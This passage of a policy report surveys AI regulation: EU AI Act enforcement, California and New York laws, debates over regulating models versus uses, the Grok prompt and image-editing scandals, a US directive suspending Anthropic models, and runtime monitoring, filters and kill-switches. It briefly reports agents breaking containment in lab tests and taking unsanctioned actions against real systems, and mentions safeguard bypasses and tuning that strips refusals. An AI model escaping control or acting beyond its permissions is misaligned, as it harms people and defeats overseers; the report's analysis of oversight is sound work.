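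Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests. The Office asked about every time a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June, contributed some of the questions.

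It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the tests. It doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test doesn't fit neatly into either category. If the lawyers are right, the EU's model rules would apply only from release, although some of the danger arises earlier, inside the company.

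The enforcement steps made public by early December 2026 were requests for information, not fines or recalls. The Commission was still gathering advice on how to test the models, and its *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on testing. It is too early to say whether the duties have made any model safer, but they have at least given officials a legal basis for asking questions that companies previously answered at their own discretion.

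### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The example model would need about eleven times as much compute to qualify. The law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties depend on the company as well as the model. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers.

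New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before release. A developer largely complies by following its own published framework and reporting incidents.

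In 2026, Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53's incident rules with the EU's, and Schwab and colleagues summarise the results. The two laws define reportable harm so differently that California's categories have no direct counterparts in the EU. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. For example, if twenty clinics each had one overdose, no one would have to report the pattern.

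Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main duties on developers | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
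| EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation for all; evaluation, incident reports and security above 10²⁵ operations | Recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
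| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Federal bill | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal bill | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Blocking a model; limiting how fast capabilities grow |

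The MONITOR Act would rely most on testing before release, and officials would need to decide what counts as safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could block a model without binding standards to cite, so they might have to argue each case from its test results. The SAFE AI Act would give officials the best view of a developer's work, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

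### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments don't regulate the model itself. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, none of which has a company training frontier models. They collected 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents up to July 2026 and coded each relevant provision by whom it binds, when it applies and what force it has.

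Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. South Korea came closest, with binding risk-assessment duties for "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and deployers. Korea and the EU were also the only jurisdictions that used a capability threshold or official designation to decide which models are covered. The other definitions mostly described a kind of model or the content it produces.

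Prohibitions targeted uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Of the provisions on assessing serious risks, fewer than a third applied before release, and fewer than a quarter required sharing the results with a named authority. In most places, a government will learn about a dangerous model only if the developer volunteers the information or something goes wrong.

This pattern doesn't show that rules on models are a bad idea. Governments without a frontier developer have less power over such companies, and may regulate hospitals and banks simply because they already do. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores best. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the whole world. They also recorded what the texts require rather than what officials do.

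The EU's rules could still affect people in the other countries, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply extra paperwork only in Europe. On the other, the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, a clinic in Nairobi would benefit from safety training that a developer did to comply with the EU's rules, but not from a risk report that only the AI Office reads.

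### Broad but shallow

Wang and colleagues make the most developed case against relying on model rules. They argue that such rules are broad but shallow because they cover many situations but address only what those situations have in common. They base this argument on four differences between general-purpose and task-specific AI.

A general-purpose model has no single use. Software that scores job applicants and software that scores loan applicants raise similar questions about fairness and explanation, so one law can sensibly cover both. But a model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and produces computer code raises different questions for each use, about suitable content, confidentiality and security flaws. A rule covering all three uses has to ignore most of what makes each one risky. It can only address technical properties such as size or training compute, which are easy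 to measure but a poor guide to harm.

General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate than task-specific software. Testers of such software know what it is supposed to do, can limit tests to the inputs it will receive, and can expect other testers to get the same result. None of this holds for a general-purpose model. Its score on exam questions may be a poor predictor of its performance at a particular job, and tuning or a different prompt can change the result. Wang and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, on this ground. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, without knowing who would use it or how.

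Third, the problems that general-purpose AI raises differ in the law and expertise they involve. Copyright, defamation, fraud and weapons control each have their own doctrines and specialists. Someone who understands fair use may know nothing about pathogens. A single AI law could leave out the people best able to help with each problem.

Finally, it is difficult to separate the contributions of the many companies behind a product. Even so, Wang and colleagues don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since developers are few and retain a great deal of control.

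They recommend that regulators look first at applications and consequences. A rule against discriminatory hiring applies whether a language model, a simple formula or a prejudiced manager makes the decision, and it doesn't become outdated when developers find a more efficient way to train models.

Their second recommendation allows technical triggers only when rules aimed at the harm are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the trigger's benefits exceed its costs. They suggest that fake sexual images of real people might justify requiring filters on image generators, because anyone can make them cheaply and they are hard to remove once they spread. They also accept that the risk of catastrophe may call for action before release.

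The third is to study the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs an idea, then genetic data, then a live organism, which has to be grown, tested and spread. Each step needs knowledge, money, equipment or materials. AI may make the early steps easier while leaving the physical ones almost as difficult as before. If so, screening orders for biological materials could do more good than another rule on models. But if AI helped people make weapons from ingredients that nobody controls, the screening would lose much of its value. Regulators therefore have to keep checking which obstacles still work.

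The charge of shallowness fits much of the existing law. The clinic's developer could evaluate weapons risks and file every report on time without ever testing the model on children's medicine. The charge is less fair to the Code's treatment of its four named risks, because a test can measure something specific, such as whether the model helps people make a particular kind of weapon. Testers can compare how well novices complete related tasks with and without the model. The results are still uncertain, but whether the model helps with these tasks is a much narrower question than whether it is safe.

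### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the related objection that whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, somebody asks for a polite email inviting a customer to open an attachment. The email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the malicious part may be in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would annoy a lot of honest businesses. Email providers are better placed to stop the fraud, because they can scan attachments and see that one sender has written to thousands of strangers.

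They therefore argue that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. They would still have experts attack models, but mainly to give early warning of what criminals may soon be able to do. Evaluation can therefore be useful even if it can't certify a model as safe.

Their position doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

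The email example works because a good defence already exists closer to the harm. Some harms have no such defence, or only an incomplete one.

### Danger that every product inherits

The main reply, from Schwab and colleagues, is that a model acquires its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and nobody can see the full range by looking at one application. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes software that sorts job applications, but not homework tutors or recipe assistants. Either of those could explain how to grow a pathogen if the underlying model had that capability and no safeguard stopped it. If legislators added homework tutors to the list, someone could still get the instructions from a travel planner. When a capability is dangerous in nearly every product, only the model's developer can address it for all of them at once.

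Systems built on a model also inherit its faults. If a model readily states doses without asking about the strength of the medicine, every clinic that uses it starts with that fault. A use-based law would rely on thousands of clinics and their suppliers to find it separately.

Products built on a model inherit its capabilities more reliably than its behaviour, since a prompt, a filter or a little tuning can change how the model acts without removing what it knows. Some dangerous behaviour appears only when a model has tools. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. No single product would have revealed this, but the tests were of models with tools and internet access, not of weights alone. A useful model evaluation therefore has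 to include the most powerful set-up that a user could plausibly build.

The case for rules on the model itself is strongest for help with biological weapons and for sexual images of children, because hardly any legitimate product needs these capabilities and the harm may be impossible to undo. A duty to protect weights from theft also belongs in model rules, because a hospital or bank can't guard weights it doesn't hold. Model rules can also cover testing, when an agent that escapes may do damage before there is any deployer to regulate.

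The argument for regulating how a model is used applies to unfair hiring, mistakes in legal documents and most fraud. The same output may be harmless or harmful depending on the situation, which an employer, court or email provider knows more about than the developer does. Cyberattacks fall between these cases and those better handled by rules on the model itself. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, so a developer may reasonably limit who gets the capability instead of removing it.

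A test before release would probably have missed the paracetamol error, because the error depends on the father's bottle. But once a few clinics have reported it, the developer can correct it for every clinic. Requiring developers to look for such reports and act on them would help more here than lowering the compute threshold.

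## What can rules on deployment configuration achieve?

A developer may need weeks to correct its model after clinics report the paracetamol error. The clinic's software firm can change the assistant's instructions the same afternoon, without changing the model's weights. Regulators could take advantage of that speed through rules on configuration, but the speed also makes inspection harder, because a company can undo a good setting as quickly as it introduced it.

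### How settings change a product

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's question as one piece of text and predicts what should come next. The clinic's assistant may give the father a volume straight away if its system prompt includes an instruction to answer briefly, but it will usually ask for the strength on the label first if the prompt includes an instruction to do so. But the prompt only influences the model, and a long or cleverly worded conversation can outweigh it.

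Permissions are stricter because they are enforced outside the model. To cancel an appointment, the model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out. If the assistant's account can only read the calendar, the software will reject the request, regardless of what the patient typed or how badly the model misunderstood. Filters and access lists also work outside the model. A filter checks messages on their way in or out, and an access list determines whose messages reach the model.

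| Setting | What an inspector could examine | What an authority could order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text in force and its past versions | Adding or deleting an instruction | The model may not follow it |
| Tools | The list of connected tools | Disconnecting one | Another tool may do the same job |
| Permissions | The account's rights, by trying a forbidden action | Read-only access, or human approval | Some products need broad rights to be useful |
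| Filters | Results on a set of sample requests | Blocking a category of request | Harmless requests get blocked too |
| Access list | The criteria and a sample of accounts | Admitting or excluding a group | People share accounts and misstate who they are |

An order to make an assistant's calendar access read-only is easier to verify than an order to tell the assistant not to cancel appointments. An inspector can confirm that access is read-only by attempting one cancellation. Testing whether the assistant follows the instruction takes hundreds of conversations, and it might still cancel an appointment in the next one.

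### Grok's instructions

xAI publishes the system prompt for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025, several users noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed a recently hired employee. The company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Publishing the prompt worked well here because the fault was a plain English sentence that anyone could read.

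*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated, and to assume that opinions taken from the media were biased. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that such a change can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

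xAI gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that it made Grok susceptible to extremist views in those posts, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement carried by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company deleted the old code and promised to publish the new prompt.

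If xAI's account is right, someone who read only the published prompt could have missed the instructions that caused the harm. A disclosure rule would have to cover all the text that reaches the model, including text that other software inserts, and require a dated record of changes.

The statement doesn't rule out the model as a cause either. A different model might have ignored the same instructions, and Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed. An investigator could run the replay that Hacker and Holweg suggest with and without the old instructions, but would need xAI to supply those instructions and the model version it was using at the time.

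Governments responded after the pause. On 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting Turkey's founder, its president and religious values (Global Voices, *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, 2025). The same day, Poland asked the European Commission to investigate (Agence Europe, *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*). The Commission summoned xAI to a meeting the following Tuesday (Swindle, *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, 2025).

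No regulator could have examined this change in the 16 hours it was live overnight. Duties that apply before a change goes live, such as testing each new set of instructions on a fixed list of provocative posts and having a second person approve it, would have had a better chance of catching the problem.

### Grok's image editing

The next scandal, in late 2025 and early 2026, lasted longer. X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people with a short request, and many used it to make people, including children, appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. Australia's regulator found that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the Australian legal definition of such material, so the count depends partly on which country's law applies.

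xAI first changed the access list. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation to paying subscribers, who could still undress women in pictures, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* points out. On 14 January it restricted the editing tool itself and began blocking images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not name. Until that day Reuters could still get sexualised images from Grok in private. The next day this seemed to have stopped, at least in some places (The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026)).

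Authorities in many countries had put pressure on the company by then, and more followed, as The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) and DW reported:

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Told X to take the images down and report back within 72 hours |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok; Malaysia restored access that month, after X added safeguards |
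| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's governor and attorney-general | Demanded answers from xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Raided X's office |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator | Opened a data protection investigation |
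| By early February | Brazil's government and federal prosecutors | Gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok spreading fake sexualised content |

Most of these authorities demanded a result and left xAI to decide which settings to change. This approach is sensible when officials can't see how a product works, but it also let xAI start with a paywall. Blocking the whole service was the crudest response, and it seems to have produced safeguards within weeks. However, xAI faced so many demands at once that nobody can attribute the safeguards to any one of them.

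Formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue or seek to have a service blocked, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the Grok case in October, and the Commission's investigation had produced no outcome by early December.

The restrictions have not fully solved the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. This finding doesn't establish when users made the images, but a company that changes a setting still has to deal with images made under the old one.

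The DSA already required X to identify and reduce serious risks from its service each year. Vergnolle found that X's three reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. A duty to assess a configuration achieves little if the company can decide which parts to leave out.

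An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help more than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. But a breach of the ban is easier for officials to prove, because they can test whether a tool performs a forbidden function without first showing that a risk report was inadequate.

Changing deployment settings may also fail to fix a problem in the model itself. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained its model on child abuse images. If they are true, disabling the editing tool would restrict access to the capability without removing it from the model's weights.

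### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards.

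Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A safety report on "the model" can't describe all three products. To approve them, an authority would have to specify which safeguards were on and who could use each version. Customers have a similar problem. If the clinic's software firm had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have needed to test its prompt on Opus 4.8 as well, because Opus 4.8 might have answered some of the questions about medicines.

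On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department. The government had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The directive required a licence before any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model.

The company switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service can estimate a user's location from an internet address and may know the country of a credit card, but neither shows citizenship, so it could easily misclassify a Canadian in Boston or an American in Toronto. When a business buys access for its staff or customers, the developer may not know who is using the model. xAI, by contrast,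 could block images by location because it only needed to know roughly where users were.

The directive therefore cut off Americans it did not cover, including defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every company had to pull a widely used model over one narrow weakness, new releases would halt.

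The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

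Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for a rule that covered every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that, without broader safety regulation, the department may have had no option except private, one-off directives. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

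The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

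Under the terms listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to counter the reported weakness, but it flags more harmless coding requests.

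The government used the access list to deal with a problem in a filter, and the problem was ultimately solved with a better filter. Nationality was a poor guide to danger, since the order excluded a hospital's security engineer in Leeds but did not restrict an American criminal's access. Still, the order shows how quickly a government can act when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", and it does not exist for open-weight models.

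### When a change makes someone a provider

The EU's AI Act is meant to account for changes to AI systems by moving legal duties to whoever makes the changes. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

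A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects compliance with the Act, or if it changes the purpose the provider assessed. The new provider then takes on duties such as risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before use.

A single sentence in a system prompt can create the third situation. If the clinic told its assistant to rank emergency patients by urgency, the assistant would be doing emergency triage, which the Act lists as high-risk. The clinic would then become the provider of a triage system, even though no one had changed the model's weights.

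The software firm would normally have to give the clinic information and technical access. But if the firm had clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, it would not have to hand over its documentation. The clinic could then have a provider's duties without the documents it needed to fulfil them. That may be fair to a clinic that ignored a warning, but it doesn't make the triage system safer for patients.

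Under a separate rule, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model extensively enough becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used for the original training. For the earlier example of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about five trillion tokens of further training.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the cutoff at one-third of a legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. A company that exceeds the cutoff has duties only for its own modification, so it must document the new training data but not the developer's. The rule spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork. But it is a poor test of danger, because a company can remove a model's refusals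 with a tiny amount of tuning and not become its provider.

Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative enough. They must monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties govern the settings only indirectly, since a clinic can meet its duty to follow the instructions even if they are badly written.

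None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most listed uses, such as triage and hiring, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the duties of a company that turns a chatbot into a triage system in Europe come from other law, including medical device and data protection rules.

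### Should the law regulate those who modify models?

The one-third rule leaves most downstream developers outside the Act's rules on models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether the law should cover them and compares three approaches.

The law could regulate downstream developers directly by requiring them to register, document their changes, test the result and report incidents. Regulators could then act against the company that made a dangerous change, without waiting for the original developer. But there are many such companies. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for customising OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, which might leave the market, or ignore the rules if they thought enforcement was unlikely. There may also be too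 few experts to assess safety properly at every company.

Rules could require a model's original developer to test how customers might modify the model, vet those customers, monitor their tuning and cut off anyone who removes safeguards. They could also require a margin of safety for changes the developer can't foresee. Several developers already do some of this, and the number of regulated companies would stay small. However, a regulator might have no power over the customer who makes a harmful change. A developer barred from certain tuning could set up a subsidiary to do it. Developers might forbid useful changes to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

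Without adding new regulation, governments could clarify how liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance. Guidance is quick to issue and lets officials try out a rule before making it binding. But many small firms may not follow it, and a victim who sues may be unable to prove which company was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone now, and duties on original developers wherever governments regulate those developers at all. Their reason for these duties is largely practical, since original developers are few, well resourced and able to take effective measures. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if modified models caused enough harm to justify it.

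Even then, the rules would apply only to downstream developers who modify a regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards in a significant way or have another reason to think the change creates an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the original developer or a very large amount of additional training. Companies that met these conditions would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

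This test would catch the removal of safeguards that uses too little compute to trigger the EU's one-third rule. It would be weaker against accidents, since even harmless tuning data can damage a model's safeguards. The clinic's software firm could cause such damage without having reason to suspect it. The test would also do little against malicious groups, since they won't register.

The advice to wait for evidence is also hard to follow. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, and suggest that this may be because harm is difficult to trace to a modification. If so, the evidence could stay scarce while the harm grew, unless incident reports recorded which model was involved and who had modified it.

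The Grok and Fable cases give some support to starting with original developers, because in each, one company's settings affected users worldwide. But xAI and Anthropic configured their own models, so neither case shows whether a regulator could supervise 18,000 firms that configure other companies' models.

### How configuration does on the six tests

Regulators can observe settings more easily than training data or weights. The clinic's system prompt, tool list and permissions might fit on ten pages, mostly in ordinary language. Compliance is harder to check when a rule requires a particular effect. An inspector can see that the prompt mentions the strength of a medicine, but has to test the assistant to learn whether it reliably asks about it.

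An identifiable party controls each setting, but one party rarely controls them all. If the assistant ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would control the classifiers, the software firm would control the prompt, and the clinic would control the calendar. A law that made the deployer responsible for the whole configuration would hold the clinic accountable for classifiers it can't inspect.

The link between deployment configuration and harm is strongest for errors that depend on the situation, like the one about the father's stronger syrup. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would not have to get past its classifiers.

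Rules on deployment configuration are weakest at preventing avoidance. A company can restore an old prompt the day after an inspection, and a customer who dislikes a restriction can switch to an open-weight model. A dated record that the company can't quietly edit would help with the first problem but not the second. The rules do best on correction, because companies can change a deployed product quickly. xAI and Anthropic each changed or withdrew a product within hours or days, though xAI's paywall and Anthropic's worldwide shutdown were bad fits for the problems they addressed.

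Deployers could use this speed better if they knew more about the model. Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer may only partly know how the original developer built a model, and may weaken a safeguard without realising it was there. The firm's prompt may also stop producing the question about strength if the model's developer updates it. If rules required developers to announce such updates and keep the old version available for a month or so, the firm could run its dosing questions on both versions before switching.

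## What can be monitored or stopped while a system runs?

The clinic's software firm can test a new model before switching to it, but it can't foresee every message that parents will send afterwards. Controls that operate during use can monitor, verify or enforce. Monitoring records what the system did, and verification gives someone a reason to believe that record. Enforcement blocks an action, limits it or stops the system altogether. Without enforcement, the clinic might log every wrong dose but prevent none of them. It also needs monitoring, because otherwise it might never learn that its filter misses half of the wrong doses.

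### One request from start to finish

Suppose the father writes to the assistant again the next evening. His daughter still has a fever, and he asks whether he can give her another dose and whether a doctor can see her tomorrow.

Before the model reads the message, two organisations check who is asking. The father logs in to the clinic's website, which connects him to his daughter's record. The developer's service checks a secret key that belongs to the software firm, so the developer knows which firm sent the question but not which parent. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari surveyed runtime controls at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found account checks of this kind at all four. These checks are less thorough than the ones banks must make on their customers.

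The system then writes a log entry. A useful entry would include the time, the account, the versions of the model and system prompt, the leaflet the assistant consulted, each tool it called and the answer it gave. Without the version numbers, nobody could rerun the question on the same system later. Several companies may keep logs for different periods. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google's standard period is 90 days. If the clinic first hears of an overdose after four months, its own log may be the only one left.

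Next, the model drafts an answer about the dose, and a filter checks the draft before the father sees it. The filter may follow a rule, such as holding any answer that gives a volume without a strength, or it may be a second model trained to recognise risky answers. Either kind makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 answers about medicines in a month and 20 contain a dangerous error. A filter that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly holds 5% of the good answers would hold 18 bad answers and 49 good ones. A nurse would have to review all 67, and two dangerous answers would still reach parents.

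For the booking, ordinary software instead compares the model's request with a written policy before the appointment is made, while the clinic can still prevent a mistake. The policy might let the assistant book any routine appointment for the logged-in family but send requests for urgent slots to a receptionist.

If the nurse finds three wrong doses in an hour, the clinic can switch off answers about medicines and leave the booking function running. The firm can disconnect the assistant at all 20 of its clinics. The developer can slow the firm's access, suspend its account or withdraw a version of the model from everyone. A wider shutdown stops more errors but takes a working service away from more patients.

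Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an automatic kill-switch works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is hard when an agent meets unfamiliar situations. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible, such as giving a patient at the clinic a dose of medication.

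None of these steps shows that the records are true. The firm might tell the clinic that it runs the tested model when it has switched to a cheaper one. A digital signature can help, because changing a signed record invalidates the signature. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and requests to use tools. These signatures let the vendor's own systems detect tampering, but they don't let a regulator independently prove which model answered the father.

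Stronger verification methods exist outside the standard products. A chip can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement about the code inside, a process called attestation. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights or the user's question, but producing one for a large model still takes far too much time and computing power for commercial use.

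### Twenty controls and how ready they are

Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, and rated how close each was to practical use. Fifteen received the highest rating.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major vendor has the underlying technology in commercial use | Monitoring: counts of usage, counts of cached and reasoning text, region of processing, customer identity. Verification: signed tool calls, evaluation reports, source citations, visible reasoning. Enforcement: access control, output filters, regional limits, rate limits, action permissions, sandboxes, suspension |
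| Near-term | Needs integration or scaling up, roughly 2–3 years | Classifying requests by which parts of a model they activate; attestation by sealed hardware |
| Requires research | Important components are missing, roughly 5–10 years | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | No working product | Energy and cost of each request as a signal for regulators |

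The top rating means only that a vendor already uses the technology, often for billing or preventing abuse, not that a regulator could rely on it. With source citations, for example, the assistant can name the leaflet it used, but the model writes the citation itself and might cite the new leaflet while repeating a dose from the old one. Evaluation reports are deployable only as the vendor's own account of its tests.

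A single entry in the table can also cover very different products. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service, but customers have to call it themselves. Google lets customers set thresholds for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. If a law required only "an output filter", the software firm could comply with any of these, and a polite answer of "7.5 millilitres" might pass through all of them.

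A cloud platform may add its own controls to the developer's. Google, for example, checks images sent to Anthropic's models on its platform for suspected child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. The developer's documents therefore don't cover every control on the software firm's assistant, and the assistant might refuse different requests if the firm moved the same model to another platform.

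Ansari's evidence comes from the vendors' documentation, mostly as it stood on 22 May 2026. Ansari searched for features by keyword and did not read every document in full (Amazon's user guide alone runs to about 4,800 pages). The survey shows that vendors describe these features, but not that the features work.

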